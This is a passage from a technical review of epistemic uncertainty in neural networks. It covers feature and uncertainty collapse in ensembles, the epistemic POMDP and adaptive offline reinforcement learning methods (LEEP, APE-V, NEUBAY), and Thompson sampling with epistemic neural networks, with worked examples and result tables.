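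The results on choosing actions were more favourable. For the three methods that separate the two kinds of uncertainty, agents that sampled from their epistemic uncertainty learned faster than agents that sampled from aleatoric uncertainty, and earned higher rewards under every type of disturbance. Their rewards stayed high when only the physics changed. Dropout and the ensemble showed these gains despite their poor detection scores, so a set of hypotheses can help an agent choose actions even when it is unreliable for detecting unfamiliar environments.

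### When unfamiliar inputs produce familiar features

A base network is trained to separate the known classes, and its features can omit any difference between inputs that doesn't help with that. Inputs that look quite different may then have almost the same features, which is called feature collapse. An epinet that takes only those features cannot distinguish the inputs. In the linear example, an epinet whose features left out the water would have given a variance of 0.2 for both floors, instead of 0.2 for the dry floor and 1.2 for the wet one.

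Ray's experiments include a small test of this cause. Adding a training penalty that pulls each class's features closer together raised the detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.1% to 93.4%, but lowered its average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. Using only the network's last features, without those from an earlier layer that retains more texture, lowered it further to 0.927. Both drops in AUROC are in the expected direction, but each comes from a single run and is not much larger than the variation between runs.

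Feature collapse cannot fully explain the ImageNet-O result. The prior network in those epinets also took the image itself as input, so the epinets' output could still vary on images with familiar features. The base network's overconfidence may have hidden that variation.

### When the hypotheses agree

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes another cause, which he calls epistemic uncertainty collapse. The clearest case is an ensemble in which each particle is the average of a smaller ensemble. Suppose half of all possible trained networks would confidently label an unfamiliar image "cat" and the other half "dog". Disagreement among single networks gives a variance score of 0.5. If each particle is instead the average of 12 networks, most particles give each label a probability near one half, and the score falls to 0.5/12, or about 0.04. The score approaches zero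 as more networks are averaged into each particle, even though the networks have learned nothing more about the image.

The uncertainty has not gone away, but has moved inside the groups. If Y is the label, G the choice of group and J the choice of network within it, then

$$I(Y;G,J)=I(Y;G)+I(Y;J\mid G)$$

The left side is the disagreement among all the networks. A score that compares only the groups includes the first term on the right but not the second. Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. As the groups got larger, mutual information on images of house numbers fell and detection slowly got worse.

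Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network already averages over many internal parts, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. He trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST at several widths. As the width grew, accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and the gap between them shrank. The AUROC nevertheless improved slightly. A score can therefore still rank inputs well when its values are lower, but an agent that asks for help above a fixed threshold would need a new threshold for every model size.

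To look for hidden disagreement, Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from one wide MNIST network, each able to do the task. Their mutual information nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks of the full width. Similar extraction from large pretrained image models gave mixed results. Kirsch says the findings fit his hypothesis but do not prove it. The collapse in uncertainty also appears in ensembles of random forests, which learn no features, so it is a separate problem from feature collapse.

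Networks also agree because they share their training data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that the members of a standard ensemble differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. Their disagreement measures how much the predictions depend on the training procedure, but not how much they would change with another sample of data.

When experimenters generate the data themselves, they can measure how much predictions vary with the dataset and with the training run. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the same process and trained ten networks on each. The spread of predictions across all 200 networks was larger than the estimate from an ordinary ensemble of ten. Every other method they tried also underestimated the spread, including ensembles that train each member on a resampled version of the data.

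### When every hypothesis is wrong

Even the spread across all 200 networks would miss an error they all share. Suppose a robot's networks all predict a delay that is half a minute too short, and the delay's true random variance is 0.01. The networks agree, so the epistemic estimate is zero. A network that also learns the size of its own errors outputs a variance of 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26, which counts as aleatoric. The robot would treat delays as unpredictable when it could learn to predict them.

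Jiménez and colleagues show that an ensemble can have low epistemic uncertainty where its predictions are wrong. Their example is a curve that wiggles rapidly on the left, where there is little noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. Regularisation, which favours simpler functions and helps networks learn from limited data, made the whole ensemble miss the wiggles. On the left, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low and its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was far too high. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, checking for bias separately, and using several methods together.

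*Can we trust our models?* replies that this goes too far. It agrees, and proves, that bias cannot show up in the spread of a calibrated model's predictions. But it argues that such a model can still be trusted locally, because calibration means that its average prediction is correct wherever it reports a given spread. This is a fair answer for familiar inputs, but it does not help much in a new environment, because checking calibration there requires labels from that environment.

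Errors that move from one estimate to the other may also help explain why aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are so hard to separate in practice. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) used repeated human labels to calculate the true aleatoric uncertainty of ImageNet photographs. This true uncertainty was somewhat correlated with the models' actual epistemic errors, so some overlap is unavoidable. The models' two estimates were considerably more correlated with each other, even when mild corruption of the images increased the epistemic uncertainty.

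In the worst case, the model cannot represent the true environment, which statisticians call misspecification. Suppose a corridor is open by day and closed at night, and the delivery robot has trained only by day. If its network does not receive the time as an input, no setting of the weights can represent the timetable. Every hypothesis that fits the data predicts that the corridor is open at midnight, and further daytime trips only make the hypotheses agree more closely. Jiménez and colleagues note that large networks can in principle approximate almost any function, but this holds only for functions of the inputs they receive.

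*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the more general objection that, with enough training data, even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not detect unfamiliar inputs. As training data accumulate, the posterior narrows to a single model, so epistemic uncertainty disappears on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

This follows only if the training data determine every parameter that matters for the new input. On the wet floor, the variance stayed near 1 after 400 dry crossings because no training example involved the weight for water. The objection is stronger for a network that uses the same weights for all its inputs, because familiar data may determine nearly all of those weights.

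### Stronger priors, augmentation and distance

Lu and colleagues conclude that their epinets' prior was too uninformative and that a stronger one should account for the possibility of unfamiliar inputs. They suggest, but did not test, data augmentation, which adds copies of the training examples with altered images or features. However, training on artificially foggy images with their correct labels makes fog familiar, so the network should become less uncertain in fog. To raise uncertainty on inputs that remain unfamiliar, the training has to reward high uncertainty on some examples.

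In Ray's detector, a small network learns to output 0.05 for familiar images and 0.95 for a mixture of noise and images of house numbers that are not in the test set. Ray recommends including real unfamiliar images, but leaving out the house numbers in an otherwise identical system hardly changed the average AUROC, from 0.937 to 0.938. The best version still reached 0.908 on the CIFAR-100 classes, which were never part of this training. This is encouraging, although three test sets are a small sample of what an agent might meet.

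The inputs to that small network include a distance from the training data in feature space. Deep kernel learning and PostNet rely on distance too, which is why they worked for Charpentier and colleagues, and the random-wave prior of Diaz-Bone and colleagues gives an ENN a similar property. How well distance works depends heavily on the features. Ray also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how widely the features spread in each direction, on an ordinary network's last layer. Its average AUROC was only 0.679, worse than plain confidence. Ray's detector uses the same distance, but on rescaled features from two layers.

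*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance, and proposes using sets of distributions instead. A robot could then report that the probability of a corridor being open is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. At midnight, such a range would reflect the robot's ignorance better than a confident "open". But the robot would still need a rule for when to widen the range, and a network that computes the same features at noon and midnight cannot provide one.

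Distance from the training data has a similar limit, and it can also raise false alarms. Newly painted walls may make this distance large for every observation without affecting the robot's route. If a floor becomes slippery but looks the same, neither the distance nor any other score calculated from the current observation can rise. The robot can detect the change only by moving and comparing where it ends up with where it expected to be.

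## Why an agent uncertain about its environment should adapt

A robot can detect a slippery floor by comparing its movements with its predictions, and use what it has learned about the building to choose its next action. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that a reinforcement learning (RL) agent, which learns a policy from rewards, generally has to adapt in this way to do as well as it can after limited training.

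The first example is a robot zookeeper that trains in some zoos and then has to find the otters in a new one. It can either look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read all the training maps perfectly, so an algorithm that maximises reward in training teaches it to rely on the map. In a new zoo, this is the better choice only if the robot reads unfamiliar maps correctly more than 95% of the time. If it reads them correctly 85% of the time, it fails 15% of the time with the map, compared with 5% if it looks through the windows.

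The map of the new zoo shows where the otters are, so strictly speaking nothing is hidden from the robot. But the robot hasn't seen enough maps to know how to read this one, so the otters' location is in effect hidden.

### The epistemic POMDP

The standard model of an agent's task is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. An MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden from the agent, so it may also need to remember what it has seen.

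Ghosh and colleagues turn an agent's uncertainty about an ordinary MDP into a POMDP. They start with a prior over possible environments M, which the training evidence D turns into a posterior P(M | D). An episode of the epistemic POMDP then works as follows:

1. Draw one environment M from the posterior and keep it until the episode ends.
2. Show the agent the ordinary state s at each step, but never tell it which M it is in.
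3. Let M determine the rewards and the next states.

At deployment the agent is in one real environment and doesn't know which. The epistemic POMDP is a way of calculating what the agent should do. Its full state is the pair (M, s), where M is the environment and s is the state within it, and the agent observes only s. M stays fixed for the whole episode, just as the epistemic index z can be kept fixed across several inputs in an ENN. In both cases, early outcomes carry information about later ones.

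If J_M(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment M, Proposition 5.1 states that

$$J_{\mathcal M^{\mathrm{po}}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\mathcal M\sim P(\mathcal M)}\big[J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)\mid\mathcal D\big]$$

The left side is the policy's expected reward in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is its expected reward at deployment, given the training evidence. The two are equal because both are the average of J_M(π) over the posterior. The best policy in the epistemic POMDP therefore also has the highest expected reward at deployment.

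The proposition assumes that the true environment is drawn from the prior. It gives no guarantee for the robot that trained only by day if the corridor is open at midnight under all of the robot's hypotheses.

In a POMDP, the best policy generally depends on the episode's history, since earlier observations carry information about the hidden part of the state. When the corridor was either permanently open or permanently blocked, the delivery robot could earn 79.7 on average over 100 trips by trying it once, but only if it remembered the result. The junction looks the same on every trip, so a robot without memory must choose with the same probabilities each time. It averages 50 if it always tries the corridor, 60 if it always takes the detour, and something in between if it mixes the two.

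Ghosh and colleagues prove that training the policy that is best in most of the possible environments can fail badly. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of the possible environments and −200 per step in the others, while waiting gives 0. Always taking the action is optimal with 99% probability, but its average reward is −1.01 per step. An agent that chooses between acting and waiting with equal probability loses half as much on average.

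Without memory, an agent's best policy may avoid every action that is optimal in one of the possible environments. Suppose there are two equally likely environments. Action A earns 1 in the first and loses 2 in the second, action B does the reverse, and action C always earns 0. An agent without memory should always choose C, although C is not the best action in either environment. An agent with memory can try A once and switch to B if it loses 2, which earns 8.5 on average over ten steps.

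### Guessing again after a mistake

Ghosh and colleagues also turned image classification into a reinforcement-learning task. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten labels it has. The episode ends when the agent guesses correctly. After each wrong guess, it loses 1 point and has to guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times.

Suppose the agent's first guess is right for 80% of new pictures, and the other nine labels are equally likely when it is wrong. A policy that looks only at the picture and always picks its first guess repeats a wrong guess 20 times, so it loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If an agent eliminates wrong guesses instead, a wrong first guess leads to four more mistakes on average, so it loses an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 point.

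| Strategy | Loss if the favourite is right | Loss if the favourite is wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the favourite | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Random mixture, no memory | 1.5 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| Favourite first, then random guesses | 0 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Eliminate wrong guesses | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The random mixture is the best an agent without memory can do when there is no limit on guesses. Ghosh and colleagues derive that it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's posterior probability:

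$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\sqrt{p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)}$$

In this example, the agent would pick its favourite label 40% of the time and each of the other labels 6.7% of the time. It would sometimes pass over a correct favourite, but it would also keep trying other labels when its favourite is wrong.

An agent that gets only one guess, as in ordinary classification, should choose the most probable label, just as the delivery robot should take the detour if it makes only one trip.

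In the experiment, the agent trained on 10,000 pictures with a deep Q-network, a standard method that learns Q-values, and learned to repeat the same label. Two variants, one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that eliminated wrong labels, did as well as this agent on the training pictures and better on new ones.

An agent without memory benefits from randomness only in the right places. In another example, an agent makes ten left-or-right choices in a row to reach a goal at either the far left or the far right, and starts again from the top if it misses. It should choose its first direction at random and then keep going that way, which succeeds on half of its attempts. If it chooses at random every time, it succeeds on one attempt in 1,024. Common training methods that encourage randomness everywhere, regardless of where the agent is uncertain, can have this problem.

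### LEEP: an ensemble of policies

Solving the epistemic POMDP exactly is impractical for an agent that sees images, since it would need a posterior over whole environments. Thompson sampling, which follows one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time, explores too much when only a single test episode counts. Ghosh and colleagues propose an approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP):

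1. Draw several random samples of the training levels, with replacement, so that each sample repeats some levels and leaves others out. Each sample stands in for one draw from the posterior.
2. Train a separate policy π_i on each sample with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. Combine the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action, then rescaling:

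$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_i\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_i\pi_i(a'\mid s)}$$

4. Throughout training, penalise each policy for its KL divergence from the combined policy.

If three of four policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy goes each way half the time. A simple average would go right only 30% of the time. When all four policies confidently agree, the combined policy hardly varies, so its randomness depends on their disagreement.

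The penalty in step 4 comes from a lower bound on the combined policy's performance in an epistemic POMDP with n equally likely environments:

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J_{\mathcal M_i}(\pi_i)-\frac{\sqrt2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\Big[\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\Vert\,\pi)}\Big]$$

Here r_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The policies therefore need to do well in their own environments while staying close enough to each other for one policy to imitate them all. The bound is a very weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99, an average square-rooted divergence of only 0.014 makes it no better than the worst possible score, so it is more useful as a reason to include the penalty.

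Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP, an ensemble of four policies, on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of a game and then played levels from the full range. LEEP scored clearly higher on the new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball than a single PPO policy trained on the same total amount of experience, and about the same in BigFish. When there were only 50 training levels of Maze, the PPO policy, unlike LEEP, got worse on new levels as it trained and ended up scoring below the random policy it had started from.

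An ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so the ensemble explains only part of the gain. Averaging the policies worked less well than taking the maximum. The team chose the four games because earlier work found a large gap between training and test scores in them, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

LEEP's combined policy has no memory. It hedges by acting randomly where its members disagree, but finding a path blocked doesn't change its action probabilities when it returns to the same state. The experiments therefore support training for several possible environments, but provide little evidence about the value of adapting within an episode.

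### Updating beliefs during an episode

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, trained agents to adapt during deployment. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try anything out before deployment. The usual approach is pessimistic and lowers the estimated value of actions that the log covers poorly.

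One example is a log of car journeys that mostly follow main roads, with a few that use a shorter side street. Ordinary training sends the car down the side street because those few journeys were fast, even if it then gets stuck in traffic. Pessimistic training keeps it on the main road. An adaptive policy starts down the side street and turns back if the traffic is bad.

Their algorithm, APE-V, trains an ensemble of value functions Q₁ to Q_n, which stand for different hypotheses about the environment. It gives each one a weight b_k, which starts at 1/n. Bayes' rule would multiply each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the latest reward and state. Value functions don't supply that probability, so APE-V uses a substitute:

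$$b'_k\propto b_k\,e^{-\delta_k^2},\qquad \delta_k=Q_k(s,b,a)-\big(r+\gamma\,\mathbb E[Q_k(s',b,a')]\big)$$

The error δ_k is the gap between the value Q_k predicted before the step and the value it implies afterwards. Suppose one value function predicts that trying a corridor is worth 1 and another predicts 0. The robot tries the corridor, earns nothing, and the episode ends. The errors are 1 and 0, so the first function's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 and the second's rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

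The substitute only roughly approximates Bayes' rule, which would eliminate the first hypothesis if the corridor were certain to be open under it. The speed of the update also depends on the units of reward. If rewards were ten times as large, the same surprise would reduce the first hypothesis's weight almost to zero.

The policy receives the weights b as an extra input. It trains on many values of b, learning for each one the action that maximises the weighted average of the value functions. The value functions also train on how b will change after each step, so they can include the value of the information an action brings. During the test episode, only b changes and the networks stay fixed.

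In one test, an agent had to leave a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked, and a CIFAR-10 photograph indicated which one. APE-V often succeeded even when only one value function in the ensemble had matched the photograph to the right door. A policy that averaged the value functions did much worse once most of them were wrong. A pessimistic policy got worse even earlier, because a single wrong value function could give the right door a low value. APE-V also learned to try nearby doors first instead of going in order of probability, which shortened the distance it walked.

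The team also used mazes from Procgen. The table gives the share of new mazes that each method solved.

| Method | 200 training mazes | 1,000 training mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Single value function | 24% | 75% |
| Pessimistic ensemble | 23% | 75% |
| APE-V | 31% | 79% |

The result with 200 mazes is stronger evidence than the result with 1,000, where the gain of 4 points is about as large as the variation between the four runs. But with 200 training mazes, APE-V still failed on more than two thirds of new mazes, although it solved 97% of the ones it trained on. Adapting among a few learned hypotheses helps only when at least one of them is nearly right.

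On D4RL, a benchmark of logged data from simulated robots, APE-V's gains were small. For example, it scored 69.1 on one dataset, compared with 67.5 for the pessimistic method it builds on, but on another it scored 98.5, compared with 101.8 for that method. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that these datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses to choose between.

### A hundred imagined environments

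*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit experiment to isolate the benefit of adapting. An agent chooses between two options 100 times. The logged data cover only the first option, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The predictions of an ensemble trained on these data differ from one another about ten times as much for the second option as for the first.

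With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent always chooses the familiar option, however good the unfamiliar one is. Without the penalty, it learns to try the unfamiliar option briefly and then settle on whichever seems better. It loses a little reward this way when the unfamiliar option is worse, but gains much more when it is better.

NEUBAY, which Ni and his colleagues built for larger tasks, follows the epistemic POMDP quite closely. It trains 100 world models, networks that predict the reward and next state from the current state and action. To train the policy, it picks one model at random, starts from a real history in the log, and runs the policy in that model's simulated environment, keeping the same model for the whole run. The policy has a memory that can cover an entire episode, so it can learn to work out from early results which kind of environment it is in.

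Without a penalty, the agent tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the log. NEUBAY limits this with long imagined runs. After H steps, the estimated value of the starting point is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j r_{j+1}+\gamma^H Q$$

where Q is the value function's estimate for the last state reached. With γ = 0.99, Q counts for 95% of its full amount after 5 steps, but for only 13% after 200. The estimate therefore relies more on the world model's predicted rewards and less on the value function, which is more prone to overestimation.

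A long run helps only while the world model stays accurate. NEUBAY stops a run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. On most tasks, a quarter of the runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. NEUBAY thus uses the epistemic score to limit how far it relies on the imagined environment, without making the agent avoid unfamiliar actions.

NEUBAY set new best average scores on 7 of 33 datasets, although only three of these gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of low-quality behaviour, and on 5 of 7 that recorded mediocre behaviour over a fairly wide range of situations. On datasets with a narrow range, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. Ni and colleagues also removed the policy's memory to see how much it contributed:

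| Benchmark | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Robotic hand, three tasks | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| Ant robot in a maze, four tasks | 43.2 | 1.3 |

Memory helped on three of the four benchmarks, with a very large gain in the maze. This is consistent with the argument for adapting but doesn't prove it, because memory may also help in ways unrelated to identifying the environment. The team also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment, which is common in this field but impossible for an agent that has only logged data.

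LEEP used an ensemble of policies, APE-V an ensemble of value functions and NEUBAY an ensemble of world models, but none of them used an epinet. NEUBAY's ensemble is an ENN in the broad sense. Reducing it from 100 world models to 20 lowered NEUBAY's average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks from 80.1 to 71.6, and with 5 models the average was 65.9. Since more hypotheses helped, an epinet is a natural candidate to replace the ensemble. It is not yet known whether an epinet's hypotheses would be varied and accurate enough over hundreds of imagined steps.

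### Four ways to adapt

In a position paper that reports no experiments, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that offline training should prepare an agent to improve after deployment. They call the result an adaptive policy prior. It needs a memory, a willingness to try uncertain actions, and the ability to change course when one fails. If h is what the agent has experienced since deployment, its beliefs should follow

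$$P(\mathcal M\mid\mathcal D,h)\propto P(\mathcal M\mid\mathcal D)\,P(h\mid\mathcal M,\mathcal D)$$

so that the posterior from training becomes the prior for deployment. The paper distinguishes four forms of adaptation, which a designer can combine. The last column applies them to the delivery robot.

| Form | Experience needed | Change to weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Little | None | The policy takes earlier trips as input, so a blocked corridor changes its next choice |
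| Planning | Little | None | The robot searches through imagined routes before it sets off |
| Test-time training | Little | Temporary | The robot adjusts its network to the building it is in |
| Continued training | A lot | Permanent | The robot goes on learning from its deliveries |

In-context learning is the simplest method at deployment, but it depends on how well the trained policy generalises. Planning can help when the new environment differs more from the log, if the robot has a good enough model. Test-time training often has no rewards to learn from, so it adjusts the policy to increase the predicted value of the states the robot encounters. Any error in the value function then carries into the policy. Continued training can correct such errors, but it needs much more experience, and if the policy almost never selects a good action, the robot may take a long time to discover that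 the action is good.

An ENN could adapt much as APE-V does, by reweighting its index values after each outcome. But reweighting can fail when none of the available hypotheses fit. In the test by Kirsch and colleagues, for example, it made a dropout network less accurate on digits.

The environment can also change after training, even during deployment. Suppose a robot considers only two hypotheses, that a corridor is always open or that it is always blocked. After 50 successful trips, it has ruled out "always blocked", so neither hypothesis can explain what it sees if someone then blocks the corridor. It needs hypotheses in which corridors can change. Ni and colleagues note that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether an agent improves through interaction. They propose adding up the agent's rewards over several episodes, both in environments that match the log and in environments that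 differ from it.

No single way of adapting suits every change, as Paudel, Xiao and Stein (2025), in *Multi-Strategy Deployment-Time Learning and Adaptation for Navigation under Uncertainty*, show with a simulated robot. It had learned to find its way through mazes in which a green path led to the goal and a blue path to dead ends. They then tested it for 50 trips in each of three kinds of maze, with a new layout every time. The robot could choose among six policies before each trip:

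- its original policy;
- a simple planner that assumes unexplored space is free of obstacles;
- two versions of the original policy with a network that makes new images look like the training images;
- two policies that learn from scratch during deployment.

| Path to the goal | Dead ends | Floor | What the robot came to rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, as in training | Blue | Grey | The original policy |
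| Grey | Blue | Green | Image translation, after 10 trips |
| Blue | Green | Grey | Learning from scratch, after 30 trips |

Image translation worked in the second maze because it swapped the path and floor colours back. In the third maze it changed almost nothing, because the images already looked like the training images. Only the meaning of the colours had changed, so the robot kept following green paths to dead ends. An uncertainty score based on the current image would probably have missed this change too.

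The robot chose between policies by replaying old trips. From the map and images recorded on a trip, a program simulated how each of the other policies would have behaved. The result is a lower bound on that policy's cost, the distance it would have travelled. Before trip k + 1, the robot chose the policy with the lowest value of

$$\max\left(\bar C^{\mathrm{lb}},\ \bar C-c\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}\right)$$

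where C̄ is the policy's average cost, C̄^lb its average lower bound, n the number of trips on which the robot used it, and c a constant. The subtracted term favours policies the robot has rarely tried, and the lower bound stops it from trying a policy that the replays already show to be bad. After each update to the policies, the program replayed the old trips, so that a policy that had improved got another chance.

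In the second maze, the average cost was 165.0 with these repeated replays, compared with 189.3 when the program never replayed old trips with the updated policies. In the third, the costs were 196.5 and 202.3, respectively. The method needs policies that a program can simulate from recorded data, and Paudel and colleagues tested it only in simulation. The method used no ensemble, epinet or other epistemic score from a network. The robot adapted by measuring how well its policies worked, which may be enough when it makes many trips and failed trips do little harm.

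An agent can also adapt within a single episode. *Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2026) presents ROAM, a method that gives a robot several behaviours learned in advance. During the episode, the robot selects and adjusts these behaviours according to how valuable each seems in the current situation.

### The case for a fixed, cautious policy

Most offline methods choose a cautious policy before deployment and do not change it afterwards. They are cautious because value estimates are least reliable for actions missing from the log, and an agent that picks the highest estimate will often pick an action whose value is overestimated. Staying close to behaviour that people have already observed also suits safety requirements where mistakes are dangerous.

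NEUBAY's results partly support this position. The best cautious method had a higher average score than NEUBAY on all four groups of benchmarks, including the D4RL walking and running tasks (83.6 to 80.1) and the ant mazes (64.9 to 28.8). Adding a penalty for disagreement to NEUBAY nearly doubled its score on one dataset, from 54.2 to 105.8. But across the D4RL walking and running tasks, a moderate penalty barely changed the average score, and a very heavy one lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4.

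The 2026 position paper argues that these methods have a different goal. A cautious policy may be the better final product but a worse starting point for an agent that will keep learning. The paper acknowledges that some caution may still be necessary, and argues that long imagined runs are another way to control overestimated values. It also argues against leaving adaptation to later training, because a policy trained too narrowly may never try the actions it needs to learn about. These arguments are reasonable when the agent will have time to benefit from what it learns. The benchmarks cannot settle the question, because most test an agent in the environment that produced its log.

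Whether an uncertain option is worth trying depends on what happens if it fails. Suppose the delivery robot believes that the corridor is open with probability one half, but the true probability is only 1%. If it tries the corridor once, it still earns 59.8 on average over 100 trips, compared with 60 from always taking the detour. But if a blocked corridor traps the robot for good, trying it earns only 50 on average, even when the probability really is one half.

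The best policy in the epistemic POMDP would then take the detour without any added penalty, as long as the trap is among the environments the robot considers possible. If every network in its ensemble wrongly predicts a way out, the robot will drive into the trap. A penalty for disagreement would not stop it, because the networks agree. Allowing only routes already in the log would stop it, but would also prevent the robot from discovering safe corridors outside the log.

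## Exploring in order to learn

An agent that only repeats actions it already knows cannot find out whether another action is better. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is one way to decide when to try something else. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable each one is, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It then learns from the result and draws again. The agent therefore chooses each action with the probability that the action is the best one, given what it knows so far.

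With an ENN, the agent draws a hypothesis by drawing an epistemic index. Suppose the delivery robot has 100 trips to make, and half of its index values predict that the corridor is permanently open and half that it is permanently blocked. As before, the robot earns 1 for taking the corridor if it is open, 0 if it is blocked, and 0.6 for taking the detour. If the robot draws an "open" index, it tries the corridor. Otherwise it takes the detour, learns nothing about the corridor, and draws again before the next trip. On average it first tries the corridor on its second trip, and its expected total is 79.5, very close to the 79.7 it would expect from trying the corridor at once. If it has only one trip to make, however, it earns 0.55 on average with Thompson sampling, less than it would by taking the detour, because the method doesn't account for whether the agent will have time to use what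 it learns.

If a task takes many steps, the agent should keep the same index for the whole episode. DeepSea, a standard test of exploration, illustrates the reason. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, so the agent learns early on to go left. As in the earlier example of ten left-or-right choices, an agent that moves at random almost never reaches the reward. Drawing a new index at every step has much the same effect, because the agent keeps switching between hypotheses that favor different directions. An agent that keeps one index per episode will go right all the way once it draws an index under which the right-hand side looks best.

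### The ENN-DQN algorithm

The 2023 paper *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* builds this idea into a deep Q-network by replacing the network with an ENN. For a state s and an index z, the ENN outputs one estimated value per action, f_θ(s, z)_a. The algorithm, ENN-DQN, works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, draw an index z from P_Z.
2. At each step, take the action with the highest value under z.
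3. Store the state, action, reward and next state in a buffer of recent experience.
4. After each step, draw a batch of stored experience and a batch of fresh index values, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.
5. From time to time, copy the weights into a second network, the target network, which supplies the training targets.

The loss for one stored step and one index value is

$$\Big(f_\theta(s,z)_a-r-\gamma\max_{a'}f_{\theta^{\mathrm{target}}}(s',z)_{a'}\Big)^2$$

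The same z appears in the estimate and in its target, so each index value has its own consistent set of long-run values. Suppose the prior network causes one index value to predict an undiscovered reward of 1 ten steps away. With γ = 0.99, training propagates this prediction back to the start, where the first action towards the reward is worth about 0.9 under that index value. This gives the agent a reason to take all ten steps.

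The network is trained at every index value on all the stored experience, regardless of which index the agent was following when it collected the data. If the agent finds no reward at the end of the ten steps, training lowers the prediction for every index value for which the network predicted a reward there.

### An informative choice that marginal predictions hide

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions and receives a reward each time. *Approximate Thompson Sampling* describes a bandit with A actions. The agent knows that all but one of them give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability each time. The last action always gives the same reward, either 1 or 0, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to each possibility.

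The agent should try the last action first. If the reward is 1, the agent should keep choosing that action, and if it is 0, the agent has lost only half a point on average. But every action has the same marginal prediction, a 0.5 probability of a reward of 1. An agent that relies on marginal predictions cannot tell which action is informative and can find it only by luck.

The usual measure of such losses is regret, the reward an agent misses by not always choosing the best action. The table gives the expected total regret if the agent has enough rounds to find the last action.

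| Strategy | 10 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Try the unknown action first | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exact Thompson sampling | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choose at random until the unknown action comes up | 2.5 | 250 |

The random strategy's regret is A/4. Half the time the unknown action is the good one, and the agent then makes an average of A − 1 other choices before finding it, each adding 0.5 to the regret. Under Thompson sampling, the unknown action is best in half of the hypotheses, so the agent tries it within a few rounds regardless of how many other actions there are.

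Predicting two rewards together is enough to identify the informative action. Two rewards from a known action agree half the time, as in the first rabbit–duck table, while two from the unknown action always agree, as in the second.

### Results on bandits and small environments

The 2023 paper also tests ENN-DQN on a harder bandit with 1,000 actions, each described by 100 random numbers. A random network with two hidden layers converts these numbers into the action's probability of giving a reward of 1. Unlike in the previous example, trying one action can reveal something about the others. The agents made 50,000 choices, and the results were averaged over 30 random seeds.

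The epinet had the lowest total regret and was ahead at every stage of learning, even against large ensembles that needed orders of magnitude more computation. Across agents, bandit performance, measured by regret, had a correlation of 0.73 with the quality of joint predictions on the Neural Testbed (90% interval 0.65 to 0.81) and −0.01 with the quality of marginal predictions (−0.23 to 0.21).

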